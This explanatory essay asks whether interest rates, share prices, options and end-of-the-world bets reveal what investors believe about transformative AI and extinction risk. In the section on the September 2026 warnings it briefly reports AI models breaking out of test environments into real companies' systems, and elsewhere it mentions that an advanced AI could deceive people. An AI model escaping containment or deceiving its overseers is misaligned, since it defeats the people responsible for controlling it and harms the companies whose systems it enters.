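Because many things affect the level of interest rates, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how yields changed around AI news. The latest version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked yields on ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds over windows of 30 and 15 trading days on each side of each release.

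Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Much of the fall came before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they estimated that a result this large would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time in the shorter window and 13 percent in the longer one. More than half the releases came in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. The results were similar when they left out any single date, including GPT-4's release, which came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, but leaving out certain sets of two or three dates could make the results statistically insignificant. This is decent evidence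 that something happened around the releases, though 30 events is a small sample.

They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Around the time of 17 releases, forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer, and the fall in yields was concentrated around these releases. Around the time of the other 13, forecasters moved the date further away, and yields did not change significantly.

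Chow and colleagues' formula implies the opposite, that yields should rise if faster AI progress makes explosive growth or extinction more likely. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either investors' expectations of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters.

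Over 30 releases, those numbers add up to a fall of about 1.5 percentage points in expected growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. For the chance to fall that far, investors would have needed to start by putting it at 2.9 percent a year or more. By the Ramsey rule, that alone would have put the real rate well above 1.6 percent, where it ended 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also find the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

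Comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-linked ones can test whether changing fears of extinction could account for the whole movement. Two such bonds that mature on the same day are both worthless if everyone has died by then, so a change in the chance of extinction should move both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. Among longer bonds, ordinary ones gained on inflation-linked ones, so investors must have changed their minds about something else as well, possibly inflation.

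Several economists have suggested ways that good news about AI could lower yields even if investors expect more growth. One possibility is that the gains go to people who own shares, while those who buy safe bonds worry about their wages. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Chow and colleagues raised the point about inequality in 2023, but expected the newly rich to dominate the market and push rates up. In Ricardo Caballero's model, the rich also dominate the market, but they push rates down because they save a larger part of what they gain.

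Another possible explanation is that yields fell because investors expected faster growth to make US government debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* discusses the falling yields, and its authors have argued elsewhere that faster growth would have this effect on the debt. If this explanation is right, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price, which counts against the explanation, although they looked only at five-year contracts.

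The asset manager PIMCO also mentions better public finances and precautionary saving by people who are less sure of their future. The precautionary motive fits poorly with Andrews and Farboodi's calculation, in which greater uncertainty about consumption explains very little of the fall. But their calculation treats the whole country as one average person, so it could miss the fears of workers who expect to lose their jobs.

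Yields may also depend on the kind of model released. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers can run or license, and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. These opposite effects are hard to explain if investors were reacting only to how fast AI was advancing.

When the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title's question "No" because yields had moved the wrong way. Andrews and Farboodi now lean toward yes because yields moved at all. Their conclusion is reasonable if it means that investors think AI matters for the whole economy, but it is not evidence that investors have put a price on extinction.

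### Why someone who foresees the end may not bet on it

The argument from low rates assumes that if investors were wrong, someone who knew better would bet against them and correct the price. The obvious bet is to short long-term government bonds. Chow and colleagues estimated that a fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60 percent of its value if real rates rose by three percentage points, so the profit could be large.

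But the profit has to arrive while it is still useful. Suppose a trader is sure that AI will kill everyone in ten years, and that nobody else will believe it until the final day. The bet pays off that day, when there is no time to spend the money. Nobody who understood this would buy the position the day before, or the day before that, and so on back to the present. The bet is worth making only if enough other people become frightened early enough. It has much the same problem if AI makes everyone rich, because the trader will hardly need the winnings when they arrive.

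The trader would do better to save less and spend more now, but one person's spending barely affects the interest rate. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government debt when Chow and colleagues wrote. A billionaire who spent an extra $100 million would have reduced the supply of savings by less than a thousandth of 1 percent of that amount. For rates to rise much, millions of ordinary savers would have to save less, or the institutions that manage their money would have to sell bonds.

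Chow and colleagues accept that a catastrophe could come too suddenly for investors to react. But they argue that anyone who relies on this possibility must believe both that AI will take over almost overnight and that investors are very poor at noticing what is coming. Otherwise, investors could make a great deal of money. They estimate that a three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of privately held US government debt by about $2 trillion.

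They add that borrowing makes sense even if other investors never recognize the risk. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that everyone will be dead next year, and you can borrow at a real rate of zero. If you borrow $10, you expect to repay only $5, because half the time you'll be dead. Borrowing remains worthwhile until the rate reaches 100 percent.

That is sound advice for someone who holds the belief and can get the loan. It does less to support the inference from rates, because one person's borrowing moves the market no more than one person's spending, and banks limit how much they lend. The reply about betting is stronger, but it depends on alarm spreading gradually. If evidence of danger builds over several years, early sellers can profit as others start selling too.

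Halperin has since acknowledged that prices are less reliable for events far in the future. He told the Future of Life Institute that prediction markets often give hopeless candidates implausibly high odds four years before a US presidential election, because anyone betting against them would have to tie up money until the election. A 30-year bond has the same problem. One commenter on the original post wrote that the trading firm Jane Street, where some staff are well aware of the debate about AI, doesn't make bets on interest rates that could take years to pay off.

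Some investors have bet that AI will be transformative. Halperin mentioned Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose hedge fund reportedly had $1.5 billion and who expects rates to rise eventually. But Halperin also said that banks and consultancies had, on average, hardly changed their ten-year growth forecasts. Low rates in 2023 were probably good evidence that most people with savings did not expect transformative AI soon, but they were much weaker evidence that well-informed traders had considered the possibility and rejected it.

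### Why a high rate could mean either doom or boom

Suppose long-term real rates rose to 6 percent and AI was clearly the reason. With impatience of 1 percent and a σ of 1, investors could be expecting either 5 percent growth with no extinction hazard or 2 percent growth with an extinction hazard of 3 percent a year, since both produce the same rate.

The 2023 model has this problem in an extreme form. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that transformative AI kills everyone, rather than making them rich, from zero to 100 percent, the predicted 30-year rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. The two rates are close because state prices depend on how much a dollar is worth in each state, and a dollar is worth almost as little to someone enormously rich as it is when nobody is left to spend it.

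Prosperity and extinction risk would affect interest rates differently if growth did not make extra money less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) features Nicholas Decker's objection that better products could make people save more. Someone who expects a treatment that adds decades of healthy life to go on sale in 2040 has a strong reason to save for it. Chow and colleagues accept that if new goods keep money valuable, prosperity might not raise the rate, whereas the risk of extinction still would. A high rate would then be stronger evidence of extinction risk, but only to someone who already knew that people valued future goods this way.

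A low interest rate doesn't show that extinction risk is low, because fear of a disaster with survivors also lowers the rate. In Barro's 2005 model, a rise of half a percentage point in the yearly chance that output halves would lower the rate enough to hide an extinction risk of 3.3 percent a year.

### Impatience and spending on prevention

If fear of extinction did raise interest rates, it would also change which investments looked worthwhile. Suppose the AI company's board could spend $10 billion on a safety program that would protect $15 billion of profits due in ten years. At a real rate of 3 percent, those profits are worth about $11.1 billion today, so the board would approve the program. At 6 percent, they are worth about $8.2 billion, so the board would reject it.

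Growiec and Prettner call the general problem the paradox of doom, because the danger makes people too impatient to invest in preventing it, which increases the danger. They suggest that this paradox, along with a tendency to dismiss unprecedented risks, helps explain why societies neglect dangers such as pandemics and advanced AI. Their companion paper, *The Economics of p(doom)*, concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety.

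The paradox is real when there are several dangers and a project deals with only one. Suppose people discount the future at 3 percent a year for reasons unrelated to extinction, and measure its value in years as good as the present one. With no extinction hazard, the future is worth 33.3 such years (1 ÷ 0.03). It is worth 25 with an annual hazard of 1 percent (1 ÷ 0.04), 20 with 2 percent, and about 16.7 with 3 percent.

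If the only danger is a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, removing it is worth 8.3 years. If there are three such dangers, removing one is worth only 3.3 years, because the other two may kill everyone anyway. Paradoxically, a person who became more worried about nuclear war and pandemics would have less reason to pay for AI safety. This paradox disappears for any measure that deals with most of the risk, since removing all three dangers at once is worth 16.7 years, twice as much as removing the single danger in the first case.

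How soon the spending would work also matters. Impatience weakens the case for a research program that might produce results in 2060 much more than the case for a safeguard that could prevent a disaster next year. Chow and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same impatience, advising philanthropists who expect transformative AI soon to borrow while rates are low and spend the money on AI safety now.

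## Reading AI extinction risk from share prices

A high long-term interest rate could mean that investors expect extinction or that they expect enormous wealth. Share prices may seem a better guide to extinction risk, because anyone who thinks AI will end badly can bet against the companies that build it. The economist Tyler Cowen has repeatedly asked why hardly any of the people who fear AI make that bet.

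### Cowen's challenge

Cowen put the question to effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do the most good and who often worry about AI. Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) lists ten of their answers, all of which he thought wrong. Some told him they didn't know when the world would end, and others asked what use money would be if it ended soon. Others asked why they should have to gamble, and he replied that for someone with their views a bet against shares is a hedge, because it offsets a risk they already face. He added that market prices "offer zero support" for their predictions.

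The science writer Tom Chivers objected that AI would most likely boost the economy enormously, so betting against shares would be a terrible idea. He also saw a real chance that AI would kill everyone, but then the bet would be pointless. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) that worried people could keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it pays off if the market price falls far enough. Cowen suspected that few of them buy puts because, deep down, they don't expect things to go so badly.

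Suppose a share costs $100 today. One investor sells it short, while another pays $2 for an option to sell it for $70 at any time in the next year. The table shows what each bet would earn before interest and fees.

| Outcome | Share price | Short sale | Put option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | $200 | Loses $100 | Loses $2 |
| Survivable crash | $30 | Gains $70 | Gains $38 |
| Panic, followed by extinction | $50 during the panic | Gains $50 | Gains $18 |
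| Extinction without warning | None | Nobody can collect | Nobody can collect |

Someone who expects a boom with 70 percent probability, a survivable crash with 10 percent and sudden extinction with 20 percent would lose $63 on average by selling short, but should still find the option a good buy. The 10 percent chance of gaining $38 in a crash is worth $3.80 to them, and the 70 percent chance of losing $2 in a boom costs them only $1.40. The option is even more attractive because a dollar is worth more after a crash than in a boom.

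Suppose another person also puts sudden extinction at 20 percent but gives a survivable crash only a 1 percent chance, which leaves 79 percent for the boom. For them, the option's expected gain is $0.38 and its expected loss is $1.58, so they should not buy it. The two people consider extinction equally likely and disagree only about the chance of a crash. If the buyer would otherwise have saved the $2, the chance of sudden extinction does not affect the decision, because neither the savings nor the payout would be of any use in an extinction.

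Cowen is right that many worried people could buy options as a cheap hedge against part of what they fear. But their failure to do so is poor evidence that they don't believe in the extinction risk. It could equally mean that they think a market crash they would survive is unlikely, or that they have never got around to buying options.

### Profiting before the end

Cowen's best argument is that a pessimist can profit if other investors become frightened before extinction. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he describes a debate in Berkeley where many of his opponents insisted that the end would come as a complete surprise, because an advanced AI could deceive people. Cowen answered that this amounts to predicting that neither events nor arguments will persuade any additional investors. He asked why anyone should hold the view now if twenty more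 years of evidence would convince nobody.

Suppose investors currently ignore the risk of extinction and a share costs $100. Two years from now, an alarming incident convinces them that AI has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone soon. If they still expect the same profits in the case where humanity survives, the share falls to $70 and a short seller makes $30. The seller keeps that money even if extinction never happens. Cowen suggested that someone who expected the world to end a few years later could spend the profits on relieving suffering in Somalia.

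However, the evidence that frightens investors may also make them expect larger profits, because an AI system that could plausibly overpower humanity could presumably do a great deal of valuable work first. If the same incident convinced investors that the share would be worth $160 in a world with survivors, its price would rise to $112, and the short seller would lose $12 despite being right about the danger. If news about AI raises the profits investors expect if humanity survives by half, the share falls only if they put the risk of extinction above one third, the same threshold as for the hypothetical AI company's board.

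In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), the journalist Matthew Yglesias finds that people who worry about AI safety mostly invest as if they expected a boom. He explains that they believe both that AI will transform the economy and that it has a real chance of killing everyone, but the first belief matters more for choosing investments. They advised him to buy shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and some recommend call options that pay off if the whole market rises sharply. Yglesias thinks that, for an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He concedes it is "a little embarrassing" that their position is so hard to distinguish from optimism.

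In the LessWrong discussion *how to hopefully ethically make money off of agi*, one participant suggested buying shares in six large companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC. A commenter later calculated that buying them in proportion to their size would have earned 60 percent a year, although a broader fund of AI shares made only 12 percent in 2024. Cowen does not count gains like these, because shareholders can expect a normal return even if their reasons for buying were wrong. He is right that a profit on Nvidia is no evidence of extinction risk, but it does suggest that people who expected powerful AI had good reason not to bet against the market.

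Timing is also a problem for short sellers. If a share rises from $100 to $300 before a panic halves its price, someone who sold it short at $100 has still lost $50. The lender would also have demanded more collateral as the price rose, which might have forced the short seller to buy the share back before the panic. Buying new put options every year avoids this problem, since each one can give the right to sell at the latest share price. But if the options cost $10,000 a year and the panic comes after 15 years, the investor will have spent $150,000 on premiums, and will be paid only if the option's seller still has the money.

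Cowen believes that many, perhaps almost all, of the bad scenarios include moments of great alarm before everyone dies. If he is right, regularly buying put options is sensible insurance for anyone who takes those scenarios seriously. Put options are much less useful to someone who expects AI companies to prosper right up to extinction.

### What a share price combines

It is hard to tell from share prices even whether investors expect transformative AI, let alone whether they expect it to kill them. In an appendix to their work on interest rates, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call the attempt "simply futile" and point out that every share price depends on real interest rates.

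This means that faster growth has two opposing effects. It raises future dividends, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to discount them. Combining the earlier formula for a growing dividend with the Ramsey rule shows the net effect on the whole stock market, if dividends grow as fast as the economy:

price ÷ yearly dividend = 1 ÷ (impatience + extinction hazard + (σ − 1) × growth)

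As before, σ is how strongly people want to keep their consumption steady over time. If σ is 1, the two effects cancel, so growth doesn't change the ratio. The table assumes impatience of 3 percent a year.

| σ | 2% growth, no hazard | 5% growth, no hazard | 2% growth, 1% yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 12.5 | 16.7 |

The extinction hazard lowers prices in every row, whereas faster growth can raise them, lower them or leave them unchanged. A falling market could therefore mean that investors expect either extinction or prosperity, and a steady market could mean that they expect both. If σ is 0.5, a jump in growth from 2 to 5 percent together with a new extinction hazard of 1.5 percent a year would leave the ratio at exactly 50. At that hazard, humanity would have about a 36 percent chance of dying out within 30 years.

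A single company's share price also depends on how much of AI's value the company can keep. Suppose AI adds $10 trillion a year to the world economy. If one developer keeps a tenth of that as profit, it makes $1 trillion a year. If competition cuts that to a hundredth, it makes $100 billion, and its customers get most of the benefit. A modest share price could therefore mean that investors expect AI to achieve little, or that they expect it to achieve a great deal but sell at very low prices. Competition already concerns investors. Landymore (2026) reports in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* that some business customers have responded to high bills by mixing in cheaper Chinese models.

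The companies that profit most from AI may not have listed shares. The public could not buy Anthropic's shares on a stock exchange until November 2026, so investors who expected it to succeed had to invest in its suppliers and business partners instead.

One reader of the appendix noted that Nvidia's market value of $400 billion didn't show what the company would have been worth if investors had expected no AI boom. Another suggested comparing AI companies with other companies, since changes in interest rates affect both. That comparison better measures the profits investors expect from AI, but it also removes most of the effect of extinction, which would end both groups' dividends at the same time.

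### AI shares as insurance against AI

*Hedging the Singularity*, the paper whose body Chen left to AI agents, suggests that people buy AI shares partly to protect themselves against losing their income to AI, as a taxi driver might buy shares in a driverless car company. The stakes held by founders and early investors would protect them best, but the public cannot buy those, so people bid up listed AI shares instead. This makes them more expensive than other shares relative to their dividends.

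In the model, a sudden leap in AI, called a singularity, has a small chance of happening each year. If people survive it, total consumption rises by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 75 percent of what it did before. With a risk aversion of 4, each extra dollar is then worth 3.16 times as much to the household. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15 to 32 percent, so their dividends grow to 3.2 times their former level, while those of other companies grow to 1.2 times.

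With the paper's other inputs, the price of either kind of share is given by:

price ÷ yearly dividend = A ÷ (1 − A)

A = 0.9046 × [(1 − p) + p × (1 − x) × 3.16 × G]

Here p is the yearly chance of a singularity, x is the chance that a singularity kills everyone, and G is the growth in dividends after a singularity that people survive, either 3.2 or 1.2. The number at the front combines patience, ordinary economic growth and risk aversion. Extinction adds nothing to the price, so a higher x shrinks the second term in the brackets.

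For AI shares this formula is only an approximation, and sometimes a bad one. In it, every later singularity multiplies AI dividends by 3.2 again, although AI companies cannot keep doubling their part of the total. With a 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, the formula gives AI shares a price of about 76 times dividends, while the exact calculation gives 26.5. The table below shows the paper's exact results, with the ratio for AI shares before the slash and for other shares after it.

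| Yearly chance of a singularity | No chance that it kills everyone | 5% chance | 10% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 / 9.8 | 10.4 / 9.8 | 10.3 / 9.7 | 10.2 / 9.7 |
| 0.2% | 11.5 / 10.1 | 11.4 / 10.0 | 11.3 / 10.0 | 11.0 / 9.9 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 / 11.1 | 15.0 / 11.0 | 14.6 / 10.8 | 13.8 / 10.6 |
| 0.8% | 21.2 / 12.3 | 20.2 / 12.1 | 19.2 / 11.8 | 17.4 / 11.4 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 / 13.3 | 24.8 / 12.9 | 23.2 / 12.6 | 20.5 / 12.0 |

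In the bottom row, the price-dividend ratio of AI shares is twice that of other shares if a singularity is never fatal, but only 1.7 times if it has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. That risk lowers the value of AI shares by 23 percent and that of other shares by 10 percent. AI shares lose more because more of their price comes from dividends they would pay after a singularity, and extinction replaces some of the singularities that people would have survived.

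A researcher cannot work backward from the premium on AI shares to the chance of extinction, as the same table shows. A 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity that is fatal 20 percent of the time gives ratios of 20.5 and 12.0. A 0.8 percent chance of one that is never fatal gives 21.2 and 12.3. The premium mostly reflects the yearly chance of surviving a singularity, which is 0.8 percent in both cases. The extra 0.2 percent yearly chance of extinction in the first case has little effect on it.

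There is little evidence that investors use AI shares as this kind of hedge. The paper's evidence is that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015. The paper includes the caveats that the Nasdaq is much broader than AI and that the gap partly reflects faster earnings growth. The same gap would appear if investors simply expected AI companies to make a lot of money. The hedge also works only if AI companies keep paying their ordinary shareholders after a singularity.

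The premium on AI shares would also fall if people expected the government to tax the owners of AI after a singularity and share out the money, because they would need less insurance. By the same logic, a listing that lets the public buy into a leading AI developer should slightly reduce the premium on other AI shares.

According to the paper's third proposition, a household that cannot hedge may choose to block AI even when it would benefit society overall. Chen writes in his preface that this proposition is incorrect as stated. He says he should have told the agents to leave extinction risk out of that part of the model, and that the result holds without it. The proposition therefore concerns fear of losing income and does not show whether people would block AI for fear of dying.

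### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, investors received an unusually direct warning when Jacob Coxon resigned after three years of researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed. According to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade and admitted that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, said that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

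Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that the warnings came after a summer in which AI models broke out of test environments and into real companies' systems. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also called for tools to slow automated AI development, according to the same report. These events are close to the moments of alarm that Cowen expects before a catastrophe.

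If investors had ignored extinction until then and suddenly adopted Hubinger's estimate, shares in general should have fallen noticeably. A share whose dividends grow by 2 percent a year and are discounted at 5 percent would lose about 9 percent of its price from a 10 percent chance of extinction spread evenly over the next ten years, with no risk after that. But the Nasdaq Composite kept climbing until it peaked on October 6, about four weeks after the warnings, according to *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* (Kotlikoff 2026).

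In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), Naveen Sarma of S&P answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and said the question does not come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might even help AI companies, since businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it, and he considered the publicity useful for a company about to sell shares. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was far less worried about the end of humanity than about operational or security failures that would cost investors money.

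This attitude makes sense for people whose job is to compare companies, since extinction would wipe out Anthropic and the furniture maker alike. The theory predicts the same indifference whether the risk is zero or 10 percent, so it shouldn't reassure anyone. One reader of Chow and colleagues' appendix made the related point that professional traders earn money by predicting which shares will rise, and that nobody pays them to find out whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 10 percent so that their clients can decide to spend more now.

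### Anthropic's first days on the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest amount in any stock market listing. The shares opened at $111.50 and reached a high of $114.99 that day, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. That implies a value of roughly $1.5 trillion at the offer price, the figure Landymore gives.

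The shares closed at $97, up 17 percent while the rest of the market fell, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026). *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower total value at that higher price, so the two figures must count different numbers of shares. Soon afterward the stock dropped 12 percent in a day, which Landymore attributes to early investors taking profits.

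In September, before the listing, Nolan had reported that the valuation could approach $2 trillion. The difference should not be attributed to the warnings, because by November 1 the Nasdaq Composite had fallen 8 percent from its peak and commentators were worried that spending on AI might never pay off. The former securities regulator Gary Gensler, for example, called the boom a bubble and expected a retrenchment.

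Several quite different beliefs about extinction fit a price of $83:

- Investors may think the risk is negligible.
- They may have taken the risk into account years ago. Dario Amodei had already given odds of 10 to 25 percent in public, so the September warnings contained little new information.
- They may have become more worried but also expect AI to be more profitable. A buyer who saw a 10 percent chance of imminent extinction could still pay $83 for a share that they thought would be worth about $92 if people survived.
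- They may not have considered the question at all, as Sarma's answer suggests.

Shares in general did not fall soon after the warnings, so investors can't have both newly accepted a large risk of extinction within ten years and kept their profit forecasts the same. This conclusion is much weaker than Cowen's claim that prices offer the pessimists no support. It concerns what investors believed, and they had no better access to evidence about the danger than the researchers who issued the warnings. But the researchers may be too close to the work to judge it well, and VandeHei and Allen note that critics accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations.

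The autumn was also discouraging for anyone who had followed Cowen's advice in August. Prices rose after the hacking incidents and the warnings, and a later fall of 8 percent would have been too small to trigger an option that pays only in a severe crash.

### What share prices can reveal

Share prices are much more useful for questions that living investors have a reason to answer, most clearly questions about expected profits. Landymore reports that Google lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a single day in October 2026, after its results showed that search advertising was growing more slowly than predicted. Investors learned a good deal that day about whether Google was making money from AI search, but nothing about extinction.

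Prices can also respond to economic damage from AI that leaves people alive. Early in 2026, investors sold shares in software companies and other professional services that AI might replace. Clark Center Forum's *A New Kind of AI Worry* identifies a post by Citrini Research as one trigger. The post described how AI could destroy many established companies' business models, and Citrini called it a scenario, not a forecast. This scenario about lost profits helped start a sell-off, while senior researchers' warnings of extinction had no obvious effect on prices. The two cases differ in other ways, however, including that the Citrini scenario identified particular companies to sell.

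The same applies to accidents. Malek's model for an AI failure is CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. If investors began to expect a similar failure at an AI developer, its shares would fall relative to its rivals'. Fear of a broader crash affects the price of protection against losses. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff*, as AI shares fell, investors bought credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, and put options.

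Investors also have reason to care about what governments do. Paul Kedrosky, himself an investor, told Peck that some people fear talk of doom could lead the White House to take a stake in an AI company. If the government received a tenth of a $1.5 trillion company without paying, the other shareholders would lose about $150 billion. They would still be alive to bear that loss, so the share price should fall as soon as such a plan looks likely.

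Researchers can use policy announcements to separate some of these beliefs by comparing AI companies with the rest of the market. Suppose a government unexpectedly delays the release of powerful AI models, and AI shares fall 8 percent while other shares don't move. The difference is a reasonable estimate of the profits investors expect AI companies to lose.

If investors also believed that the delay had cut near-term extinction risk by one percentage point, every share should gain about 1 percent, which would be hard to tell from an ordinary day's movement. The delay would also affect companies that had hoped to use the new models, so their shares could fall even if investors believed the decision had reduced the risk.

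## Bets and contracts that pay before a catastrophe

Short sellers need other investors to become frightened before the catastrophe. Two people who disagree about extinction can avoid that problem by writing a contract that pays the pessimist first.

### Prepaid bets

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that does not share human aims has ended the world by January 1, 2030. Under the published terms (Caplan 2017), Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface. He would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he could not collect after it ended.

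If Yudkowsky is right, he has an extra $100 to spend before the end and never repays it. The bet makes sense for him if he thinks extinction is likely enough, but the threshold also depends on how much he prefers money now to money in 2030 for other reasons. If he discounts later money at a real rate of r a year, the threshold is:

break-even probability of extinction = 1 − ((1 + r)^13 ÷ 2)

| Real discount rate | Break-even probability |
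|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | About zero |

Caplan considers it mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 percent, because at that rate $100 would double by 2030 anyway. In a comment, Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

The risk of default makes the implied probability even harder to infer. Suppose Caplan thought extinction impossible but saw a 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky would not pay. His expected return would be 3.7 percent a year, the same as if he trusted Yudkowsky completely but saw a 20 percent chance of extinction. The two risks are also related, because someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for a payment due in 2030.

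Collateral would protect Caplan but could defeat the purpose of the bet. If Yudkowsky had to set aside $200 to guarantee repayment, he would have $100 less to spend before the catastrophe than if he had never bet. A house would work better as collateral, because its owner can keep living in it.

Yudkowsky's acceptance of the bet reveals little about his beliefs, since he said it did not necessarily represent a strong view about the odds. He explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, so he jokingly tried to exploit Caplan's record by having him bet on humanity's survival.

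*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) describes Caplan's second bet, with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030. His money would double in less than four years, a real return of at least 19 percent a year. With a discount rate of 2 percent, Colbourn would need to put the chance of extinction above about 46 percent to come out ahead. Colbourn might also accept worse terms for the publicity, which Sumner had suggested was the real point of the first bet.

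A reader of the 2017 post described a different bet, in which the reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligence that does not share human aims and the world survives. This bet bears more directly on whether such an AI would be deadly, and the winner can always collect. But its price still combines the chance that anyone builds the AI with the chance that people survive it.

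### Borrowing at a fixed rate

A loan until 2030 is better than a prepaid bet for anyone who can borrow at a lower rate than the bet implies, however likely they think extinction is. In 2017, borrowing $100 for 13 years at a fixed real rate of 3 percent would have meant repaying $147, compared with the $200 owed under Caplan's terms. The lender bears the risk of both extinction and default. If other people become frightened and interest rates rise, the borrower keeps the old rate.

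Ordinary loans are less convenient than this example. A mortgage usually requires monthly payments, so the borrower repays part of it before any catastrophe. Banks also want proof of income or collateral.

Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years. He thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. That is a fair challenge to someone nearly certain that everyone will die within a few years. But a 10 percent chance of extinction spread over a decade justifies paying only about one percentage point more interest a year, and leaves a 90 percent chance of having to repay the loan.

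### Markets on earlier signs

Real-money markets already cover disasters that leave survivors. Aeon reports that bets on the Los Angeles wildfires passed $1.2 million on the betting site Polymarket by mid-January 2025. Similar contracts could pay out after a large AI accident, an international treaty or a model's failure in a safety test. The winners could collect, with only the ordinary risk that the other side would not pay.

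In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, gave a 70 percent chance.

Getting from such a forecast to the chance of extinction requires two more numbers:

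chance of extinction = (chance of the sign × chance of extinction if it appears) + (chance of no sign × chance of extinction without it)

A market on accidents estimates only the chance of an accident, so readers must judge for themselves how an accident would change the chance of extinction. Suppose the market price implies a 30 percent chance of a large accident. One reader thinks extinction has a 20 percent chance if the accident happens and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't, which gives 13 percent overall. Another expects an accident to bring strict regulation, and thinks extinction has a 2 percent chance if it happens and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't, which gives 4.1 percent overall. If the implied chance of an accident rises to 50 percent, the first reader's estimate of extinction rises to 15 percent, while the second's falls to 3.5 percent.

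Some of the institute's forecasters reasoned like the second reader and expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A treaty is also ambiguous, since governments might sign one because they are cooperating well or because they have seen something alarming.

Researchers have tried to link near-term events to the risk of catastrophe by asking people what would change their estimates. In one project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

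The institute's 2026 survey took a similar approach. The median expert gave AI a 2 percent chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid. If those were the only possibilities and market prices implied a 50 percent chance of rapid progress, the combined estimate would be 6 percent. But this estimate depends on the experts' two figures, which the market does not test, and it concerns a catastrophe that could leave billions of survivors. A court would need similar figures to set punitive damages after a smaller accident.

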